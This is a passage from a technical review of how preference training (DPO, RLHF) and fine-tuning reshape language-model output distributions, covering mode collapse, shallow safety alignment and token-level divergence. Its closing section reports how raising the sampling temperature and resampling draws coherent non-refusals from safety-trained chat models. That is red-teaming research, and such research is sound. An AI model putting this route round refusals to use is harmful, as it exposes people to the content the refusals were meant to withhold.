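On-policy training would sample E only about once in 1,000 draws, but a fixed dataset that contains E pushes it down on every pass. The push weakens slowly as the gap h grows. At β = 0.1, a gap of 14 still leaves it at about 40% of its original strength. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes squeezing to this slow weakening. Rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability can have a small loss and still produce a large, noisy gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds the same squeezing under DPO and contrasts it with GRPO, which trains on new responses at every iteration.

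Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by training six small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, unrelated sentences and scrambled words. All of these kinds of response became less probable during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data).

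That sum measures how peaked the next-token predictions have become. It is not the probability of a response the model would write, because the most likely tokens at each position need not form a sentence together. It does show that DPO concentrated probability on tokens that were already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

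During DPO, rephrasings of both preferred and rejected responses lost probability, although the model was not trained on these rephrasings. Those of rejected responses lost probability faster, so the preference generalised to new wordings.

### When preferred responses become less likely

The largest falls come from Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset at β = 0.1. The table shows average changes from the supervised fine-tuned model, in natural-log units for whole responses:

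| Text | Change in log-probability | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses | −11.90 | 1/150,000 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 | 1/280 billion |
| Most likely output | +5.85 | 350 |
| Other texts | −24.76 | 1/57 billion |

DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses by 14.45, as its loss is designed to do. The factors look extreme because they apply to whole responses. In a 100-token response, a fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes each token about 11% less probable on average. Mouiche and Bahi describe the last row as the remainder of the distribution, but they measured it on a few kinds of text, some of them unrelated to the prompt or deliberately scrambled. Their result is evidence that some very unlikely strings became much less likely, but it doesn't cover the whole tail.

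The size of the effect is also uncertain. Mouiche and Bahi report in an appendix that preferred responses fell by 4.84 under DPO, with the same model and the same stated training budget. In other models trained on the HH data, preferred responses fell by 6.24 (Qwen1.5-7B) and by only 0.06 (LLaMA-7B). Preferred responses rose by 1.13 when LLaMA-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses.

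Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found a similar split. Preferred responses became less likely when Pythia-1.4B trained on AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated preferences, and more likely when Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback. They suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs are easier to separate because the responses come from models of different ability, and that a larger model has more capacity to separate them. In a small artificial problem, preferred responses became more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many.

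Shared weights can produce such falls even without squeezing. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. For a small step, the preferred log-probability changes in proportion to |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻, and the rejected one in proportion to g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|². Suppose |g⁺| = 1, |g⁻| = 2 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.2, as might happen when the responses share many phrases. The preferred log-probability then falls by 0.2 units and the rejected one by 2.8. The gap between them widens by 2.6, so the loss improves even though both responses become less likely.

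A drop in the preferred response's probability can also be desirable. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, the best policy moves probability to a better response. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose rewards depend on two shared features. Suppose the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the dataset compares only the responses worth 1 and 5.5. (The reward weights printed in the paper are reversed, which would make a response in the dataset the best one.) A model that learns how the features affect reward can predict that the unseen response is better than both. If the three responses start with equal probabilities, the optimal policy at β = 10 gives them 20%, 31% and 49%, so the preferred response falls slightly from 33%.

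Song and colleagues then simulated 100 responses with 16 shared features and drew comparisons only from the first 50. Both DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. In a further test with 500 unrelated responses, DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but the data gave no information about which of those were good. Whether the freedom in the loss does harm therefore depends on how well the model generalises from its training pairs.

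### Forward KL or mode-seeking?

Ji and colleagues connect DPO with forward KL, which is mode-covering, while Tajwar and colleagues classify DPO as mode-seeking. The two claims are compatible because they are about different things.

The theorem from Ji and colleagues covers an extended version of DPO. For each prompt, the reference model generates K responses, and a reward model gives each one a score r. Training then matches the policy's relative weights on these responses to proportions given by exp(r/β). As K goes to infinity, the gradient becomes that of the forward KL from the tilted distribution to the policy, KL(π* ‖ π). Ordinary DPO uses K = 2 and a single human choice instead of the scores.

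DPO's freedom comes from unseen responses, and there are none in that limit. If Policy 1 from the three-response example is the tilted distribution, the forward KL from it to Policy 2 is 2.65, yet the two policies have the same DPO loss. Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs therefore does not minimise forward KL.

Ji and colleagues also propose EXO, a counterpart of DPO based on reverse KL. With two responses per prompt, its loss likewise depends only on h, so changing the direction of the KL does not constrain unseen responses. EXO still performed much better than DPO at summarising Reddit posts. In GPT-4 evaluations, its summaries beat those of the supervised model 83% of the time, compared with 57% for DPO. Part of this advantage may come from EXO's softened labels, which set a finite target for the gap. When both methods were trained on reward-model scores instead, which give both soft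 targets, EXO's win rate was still higher, at 88.5% compared with 70% for DPO.

Ji and colleagues sampled 256 responses to one film-review prompt from the reference model. Compared with the tilted distribution, the DPO policy gave too much probability to what they call the long tail. Those responses appeared among just 256 ordinary samples, so they belong to the less likely part of the bulk, and the result provides little evidence about responses too rare to sample.

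Tajwar and colleagues use "mode-seeking" to describe how quickly probability moves. They state that offline contrastive methods such as DPO do not optimise reverse KL. They argue that probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to outputs that are already likely under the policy, much as in the squeezing effect.

They also compare one gradient step of forward KL with one of reverse KL, for a model with a separate score for each response. If p is the current distribution and q the target, the changes in the scores are proportional to

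forward KL: q(y) − p(y)

reverse KL: p(y) · [log (q(y)/p(y)) + KL(p ‖ q)]

Suppose A and B should each have a probability of 45%, but the model currently gives A 10% and B 1%, with the rest on a third response. The forward-KL step raises the rarer response, B, more than A, increasing B's score by 0.44 and A's by 0.35. The reverse-KL step raises A's score by 0.33 and B's by only 0.06. Both methods would eventually reach the same target in this model, but developers usually stop training long before convergence, when a policy trained with reverse KL could still heavily favour A.

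### Training on fresh samples

If training used the policy's own outputs, the previously unseen response in the three-response example would appear in the training data. Policy 2 produces it 99% of the time, so nearly every new pair would include it, and a reward model could score it.

Tajwar and colleagues tested a form of DPO in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the DPO loss trains the policy on the resulting pairs. On artificial tasks that rewarded responses of particular lengths, this method learned faster and reached better solutions than either offline DPO or on-policy reinforcement learning. It helped most when the best responses were rare under the reference model, and all the methods did about equally well when those responses were already common. One possible reason for the gain, based on the squeezing analysis, is that rejected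 responses sampled from the policy are usually fairly likely, so making them less likely spreads probability more widely.

Fresh pairs require a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid. Song and colleagues propose a cheaper hybrid called HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty, estimated on new responses from the policy. Nobody has to label or score these responses, because the penalty needs only their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. On the Reddit summarisation task, HyPO stayed closer to the reference model and won more comparisons judged by GPT-4:

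| Model and method | Reverse KL from reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B, HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

HyPO's win rates remained below PPO's. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO's extra sampling increased the time for one pass through the data from three hours to 18. HyPO also penalises distance from the reference model without judging quality, so it does not discourage bad responses that the reference model already produced often.

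### Limiting the push on rejected responses

Other remedies keep the fixed dataset and reduce the damage from rejected responses that have become very unlikely. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that neither was rare when DPO began. This slowed the fall in the probability of other responses. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, however, preferred responses still became less likely after the same preparation (−12.20, against −11.90 without it).

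Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor g between 0 and 1. In one version, g depends on the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The factor is almost 1 when that mean is 0.2, exactly 0.5 at 0.1 and less than 0.1 at 0.05. Training therefore pushes down much harder on probable rejected responses than on those that are already improbable. In another version, g depends on the response's least likely tokens instead.

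They compared Gate-DPO with two earlier methods that also limit the push. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error that gives the gap a finite target. Cal-DPO adds a target for each response's own log-ratio, which at β = 0.1 is +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. For Pythia-410M on the HH data, the changes in log-probability were:

| Method | Gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated texts |
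|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Most of the improvement is possible without a gate. IPO's finite target removes nearly all of the fall in the probability of preferred responses, and Cal-DPO reverses the fall. With gating, this probability rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

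Gating also breaks the tie between the two policies in the three-response example. With g fixed at 0.5, the effective gap is 2.6 for Policy 1 and 0.5 for Policy 2, so Policy 1 now has the lower loss. But the loss still has no term for the unseen response or any other text that nobody has compared, so it does not penalise a policy for producing such text.

The evidence that gating improves the generated text is weak. Gated models won 52% to 69% of comparisons in 32 match-ups judged by GPT-4 or GPT-5.4, but each match-up used only 30 prompts. Both the gated and the ungated Pythia models often repeated themselves in loops, and in one published example the judge preferred an answer that repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times.

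## How much of the ordinary output changes, by token and by whole response

Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model with its base model one token at a time usually find that the two agree at most positions. Those who compare whole responses often find a large loss of variety. Both can be true because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so large changes at a few tokens can greatly change the probability of the whole response. Many of these comparisons use the base model as the baseline, so they measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

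### Where the base model ranks each chosen token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a simple test of how far a tuned model has moved from its base model:

1. Give the tuned model an instruction and let it write a response, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position, show the base model the instruction and the response so far.
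3. Look up where the tuned model's next token stands in the base model's ranking.

A position in a response is *unshifted* if the base model also ranks the tuned model's top token first, *marginal* if it ranks that token second or third, and *shifted* if it ranks it lower. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions across 1,000 instructions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share is slightly higher than the 5% to 7% that Lin and colleagues report for the three model pairs they tested.

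The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one example, the chat model answered "Chihuahua", and the name and the facts about the dog's size were mainly at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the format and style of its answers.

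Of the tuned models in the three pairs, only Llama-2-Chat had preference training, in the form of RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning. The similar results for all three suggest that both kinds of training shift only a small share of tokens, but they don't show how much of the shift in Llama-2-Chat came from RLHF.

The test also makes agreement much easier for the base model, because it predicts each word from the words the tuned model has already written. Given only a question, a base model might write three more questions, but after "Thank you for asking! The", it will probably go on to answer. The 77.7% figure therefore measures agreement on text that the tuned model generated, which the base model might almost never produce by itself.

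A token's rank can also stay the same while its probability changes a lot. If the top token's probability rises from 40% to 99%, the position counts as unshifted, although the chance of sampling any other token has fallen from 60% to 1%.

### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning on mathematics

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares next-token distributions instead of ranks, though its models were trained with RLVR, not on preferences. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the two trained versions learned mathematics with DAPO and with SimpleRL, a GRPO-based recipe that restricts updates more tightly than DAPO. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. At every position in each response, Meng and colleagues computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' distributions, which ranges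 from zero for identical distributions to a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The difference between the next-token distributions before and after training was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain why most of its distributions barely changed. When Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a tighter limit on how much one update could raise a token's probability, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger.

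Supervised fine-tuning changed many more token positions than reinforcement learning did and spread the changes across the whole response. Relative to the size of the weights, it also changed them 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did in the 32-billion-parameter model and 7 times as much in the 7-billion-parameter model. But the supervised model learned from 42,000 solutions written by another model, while the reinforcement-learning models learned from their own. Some of the difference may therefore come from the unfamiliar text rather than the loss function.

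To find out whether the few changed positions matter, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. In one direction, the base model wrote the solution, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the other, the trained model wrote and the base model supplied those tokens. The counts below include only swaps that actually changed the token:

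| Problems and method | Writer | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
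| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy, or to erase SimpleRL's gain. Meng and colleagues also capped the number of swaps and let the original model finish the response alone. Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the cap increased, so no single swap accounted for the gain. Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable to a reader, but enough of them together ruined SimpleRL's solutions.

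The procedure runs the trained model at every position to find where the two models differ. The base model doesn't have that information when it runs alone, so the 38 token swaps show where the models differ but not how easily the base model could solve the problems without help.

At the positions that did change, the trained models' most likely tokens were mostly ones the base model already made plausible. Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was already the base model's most likely token. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Supervised fine-tuning promoted such unlikely tokens more often.

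On-policy sampling may explain this bias towards existing candidates, since training cannot reward a token that the policy never samples. Preference training with on-policy samples should have the same bias. The exact shares of unchanged positions are less likely to hold for conversation. Most of the unchanged positions were digits, operators and other parts of equations, and a conversation contains far fewer tokens that the context determines so fully.

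### The first tokens change most

The changes are largest near the start of a response. Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence between base and tuned models fell with position, while the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose, sometimes to nearly 1. After about five tokens, that token's average rank in the base model was already better than fifth. Meng and colleagues also found the largest average divergence at the start, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

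The pattern has attracted most attention in safety training. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the KL divergence at each token position between safety-trained chat models and their counterparts without safety training. The divergence was heavily concentrated in the first few tokens, which they call *shallow safety alignment*. The first tokens of an answer to a harmful request usually determine whether it is a refusal, so a model can become much safer with little change to later tokens. Qi and colleagues also found that a model without safety training became about as safe as a safety-trained one when they made it more likely to begin with a standard refusal.

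*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one model family, the KL divergence between the tuned and base models on harmful requests was about 1.8 at the first positions and fell to about 0.5 later. The paper's token analysis appears to compare models from two different releases, the Llama-3.1-8B base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the caption of the KL figure mentions only Llama 3.1 8B. If the KL figure uses the same pair, part of the divergence could come from differences between the releases and not from safety training.

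A KL divergence of 0.5 per token is also substantial, because it adds up over a long response. Later tokens can therefore account for most of the total change, even though early tokens change more individually. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses equals the sum of the expected divergences at each position, with the contexts drawn from the first distribution. If the first five tokens of a 100-token response contribute 1.8 each and the other 95 contribute 0.5 each, the early tokens add up to 9 and the later ones to 47.5, which is 84% of the total.

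Bach and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker training gradients at later positions. To look for unfinished training, they counted *base-favoured tokens*, which get more probability from the base model than from the tuned model. In harmful contexts, they found 45 at the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words.

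These counts are weak evidence that training left something unfinished. Both distributions sum to one, so any change makes some tokens less probable than before, and even perfect training would leave many tokens that the base model favours more than the tuned model does. The counts also ignore the size of each change, so a token that falls from 0.2 to 0.19 counts the same as one that falls from 0.2 to 0.0001. The tuned model may therefore be very unlikely to produce a token that the base model favours more.

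Some newer training methods do not produce the early peak. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train reasoning models for safety. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before it decides whether to answer. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Shallow change is therefore a result of common training recipes rather than a limit on what fine-tuning can do. The position of the largest change also depends on when the model decides whether to answer, so it comes later in a model that deliberates first than in one that decides in its first word.

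### What these divergences cannot detect

All the divergences above weight tokens by their probability. Suppose fine-tuning cuts a token's probability at some position from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion. The token is now 10,000 times rarer, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0000035. Meng and colleagues' threshold for a large change is almost 30,000 times higher. A rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ would produce an equally small divergence. The probabilities of thousands of rare tokens can therefore rise or fall by large factors at a position with "near-zero" divergence.

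Truncation removes even that faint trace. For their main results, Meng and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.7 and computed the divergence on the truncated distributions, which excluded many tokens outside the top 70% of probability. They found the same sparse pattern when they repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions, so truncation did not create the sparsity. The repeated measurement still doesn't show how the tail changed.

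The ranking test records only where the tuned model's chosen token ranked in the base model's list, so it gives no information about the tokens the tuned model did not choose. These studies describe the bulk of the distribution, and their results are equally consistent with an unchanged tail and a completely rearranged one.

### Variety across whole responses

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) give the clearest comparison of whole responses before and after RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. PPO started from the supervised model and used it as the reference model, so the comparison isolates preference training. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 and measured variety by the number of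 distinct word sequences, the average distance between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other.

Summaries produced after RLHF varied much less in wording and general meaning than those produced after supervised fine-tuning, but contradictions were about equally common.

Kirk and colleagues also compared single summaries of different posts. RLHF reduced variety here too, though only slightly, even though the posts themselves differed. They describe this as a mild form of *mode collapse*, in which a model drifts towards one style whatever the prompt. Selecting for high reward does not explain the drop alone, because they also drew 16 summaries for each post from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. Across posts, these summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's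 usual ones, or more so, on the first two measures.

A heavier KL penalty lowered both the quality of summaries and their variety for the same post, although Kirk and colleagues had expected it to restore some variety. Since a heavier penalty moves the optimum closer to the supervised model, this result suggests that the training process, and not only its optimum, contributed to the narrowing.

In the experiment on following general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between supervised and RLHF models. They suspect their measures may have missed one, because the measures suit outputs of about a sentence and can mislead when one model writes longer responses than another. The loss of variety is well established for short summaries, but this experiment does not show how large it is in ordinary conversation.

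### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured variety directly from the model's probabilities. Their *branching factor* is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or the number of equally likely options at each step that would give the same uncertainty. It would be 2 for a model that always chose evenly between two tokens and 1 for a model that never varied.

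Yang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks that ranged from exam questions to story writing. Fine-tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. At the start of a response, the branching factor could be ten times lower, for example 1.2 instead of 12. Fine-tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

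These figures come from distributions that Yang and colleagues truncated at 0.9, which exaggerates some differences. If the leading token has a probability of 0.85, at least one alternative survives truncation. At 0.92, only the leading token survives, so the measured entropy at that position is zero, even though the untruncated model would pick another token 8% of the time. A modest rise in the leading token's probability can therefore remove all the measured entropy at a position.

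The branching factor also fell over the course of the response in base models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens. The branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued, with or without fine-tuning. Models seem to become more predictable as they condition on more of their own text. This gives another reason why base and tuned models differ less at later positions. Once the context nearly determines the next token for both, their distributions have little room to differ, regardless of the training gradients.

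Most of the narrowing may happen before preference training. On story writing, Yang and colleagues measured public checkpoints that shared one supervised starting point. The branching factor fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, and to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. An iterative form of DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on the model's new outputs, avoided part of the second drop.

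In OLMo-2, an open model family with published intermediate checkpoints, the training stage that reduced the branching factor more differed between the two model sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning and 25.6% for DPO.

Other studies also disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes that earlier studies attributed narrow storytelling to DPO, narrow creative writing to reward-based training and narrow reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* supports the finding about reasoning. On reasoning tasks, pass@k fell quickly during supervised fine-tuning even as pass@1 rose, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. *Attributing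 Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that supervised and reward-based training affect variety differently at the level of tokens and of whole outputs, so which stage appears responsible may depend partly on the measure a study uses.

### Lost variety or merged answers?

Responses can differ less from one another without losing information. If a base model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, a tuned model that always explains both sides will look repetitive, but each user learns more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that merging answers in this way and removing poor ones explains much of the apparent loss.

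They used 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. For each question, they drew five responses per model and measured how many word stems each pair of responses shared. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. On the controversial questions, the results were:

| Model | Helpfulness | Overlap between responses | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
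| Llama 2 base, prompted with sample answers | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 98 |

Llama 2 Chat's responses overlapped with each other twice as much as the base model's did, but they were also eleven times as long. The base model usually took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both. On the forum questions, Lake and colleagues looked for content in the base model's responses that was missing from the chat model's. Base model responses with a lot of this content tended to score badly for helpfulness, and the helpful ones mostly repeated points the chat model had made.

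The table also contains evidence that merging is not a complete explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses overlapped more than Llama 2 Chat's although they were only a quarter as long, so their similarity cannot come from packing more viewpoints into each answer. An answer about a controversy can include two sides, but a user who asks for a story wants one story, so merging does not explain the narrowing that Yang and colleagues found in story writing. The short summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiment also leave little room for merging.

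Response length also affects the branching factor, because the branching factor is an average per token. If one model writes a 50-token response with a branching factor of 4, the total entropy is 50 · ln 4 ≈ 69 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If a second model writes a 550-token response with a branching factor of 1.3, the total is about 144 nats. The second model is far more predictable at each token but has many more possible responses. Neither the branching factor nor the total entropy measures how many different ideas a user would see, and most of the second model's possible responses may be rewordings of the same few points.

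Lake and colleagues then tested whether the base model could already produce responses like the chat model's. They prompted it with sample exchanges and hints about the desired content. Its responses were as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's were to each other. The base model can therefore write such answers in a suitable context, but they may not have been probable given only the question, and the hints supplied some of the content.

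### The dispute over mode collapse

Public discussion of the subject began with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post in which the pseudonymous researcher janus described odd behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and wrongly attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older davinci model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, it tended to return to the same closing sentence.

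The post originally blamed RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that the model had instead been trained with a similar method that used the same human feedback data. OpenAI later explained that this method was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score.

The rebuttal *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no strong preference for 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, none of the base, supervised and RLHF models consistently had the highest entropy. The rebuttal argued that the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy near its starting point, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty.

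However, the ratio rule implies that the penalty restrains the policy only weakly at the usual settings. If a reference model gave 101 numbers equal probability, a reward advantage of 0.23 for 97 would make the optimal policy answer 97 about half the time at β = 0.05. Whether a given RLHF model strongly favours one number may therefore depend on small, accidental differences in the rewards it was trained on, and a few prompts on one model cannot settle the general question.

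One commenter replied to the rebuttal with a better objection, that next-token entropy can miss sameness across whole responses. The commenter had found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry, and gave the example of an earlier OpenAI model that was trained too hard to produce positive text and ended its stories with a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model may have many options at every step and still always end with the wedding. The rebuttal's writer agreed that this is hard to measure and had tried comparing embeddings of whole responses, without useful results.

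Kirk and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than either side had, because it compares supervised and RLHF versions of the same model. It supports the view that RLHF can narrow responses further after supervised fine-tuning. But text-davinci-002 shows that supervised fine-tuning can produce strong mode collapse without any reinforcement learning, and the branching-factor results suggest that the supervised stage often narrows the output more than RLHF does.

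### From tokens to whole responses

A short calculation connects the two levels. Take a 500-token response in which fine-tuning changes only ten positions. At each of them, the model chooses between two tokens, and training raises the first one's probability from 0.3 to 0.9. The path that takes the first token all ten times becomes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as probable:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
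| Probability of the first token at each position | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of choosing the first token all ten times | 0.0000059 | 0.35 |
| Effective number of paths (exponential of the entropy) | 450 | 26 |

The ranking test would class 98% of positions as unshifted and the other ten as marginal, because the base model ranked the promoted token second at each of those ten. Yet fine-tuning has raised the frequency of a sequence of choices from about one in 170,000 responses to one in three.

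If the tokens at the other 490 positions, which seem unchanged, each became just 1% more probable, the probability of the whole response would rise by another factor of about 130. The branching factor compounds in the same way. Over 100 tokens, its small drop from 2.35 to 2.17 after DPO or PPO cuts the effective number of responses by a factor of about 2,900, and the earlier drop from 4.05 to 2.35 cuts it by a factor of more than 10²³.

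The responses that lose probability are harder to notice. In the ten-position example, the base model's most common response used the second token at all ten positions and had a probability of 2.8%. After training, its probability is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Each of its tokens still has a 10% chance at its position, so a response can move from the bulk of the distribution into the tail without containing any rare tokens.

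## What changing the sampling temperature reveals

Raising the temperature makes a model pick its less likely tokens more often without changing its weights. This gives researchers an easy way to look for behaviour that preference training made rare but did not remove. But it also makes every other unlikely token more likely, including tokens that make no sense in context.

### How temperature changes probabilities

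Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and higher values flatten it. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal token 99.9% of the time and with a compliant token 0.1% of the time. At T = 2, each probability becomes its square root before rescaling, and the compliant token rises to 3.1%. But real vocabularies also contain a great many tokens that fit nowhere in the reply. Adding 100,000 junk tokens with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each changes the outcome:

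| First token | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 90.1% | 23.8% |
| Compliant | 0.1% | 0.90% | 0.75% |
| Junk, combined | 0.01% | 9.0% | 75.4% |

The compliant token is less likely at T = 2 than at T = 1.5, because the junk tokens gain weight faster than it does. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit in practice. For most of the models it tested, the share of valid outputs held steady up to T = 1.5 and collapsed at higher temperatures.

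Some truncation rules remove much more of the junk than others. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, applied after the temperature, would still keep about 87,000 of the junk tokens at T = 2. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which uses that threshold by default. The paper's detector flagged 70.5% of the model's responses as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.

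A newer rule called min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. At T = 2, a 2% threshold would remove all the junk and keep the compliant token, while a 5% threshold would remove both. Truncation uses only probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a suppressed behaviour from equally improbable noise.

### Refusals at higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues tested seven chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples per prompt at several temperatures. Three judge models labelled the responses by majority vote. At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of samples were still refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and prompt sets. The rest were a mixture of real answers and garbled text.

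The risk is larger for someone who can try repeatedly. The table shows the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal:

| Model | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% |
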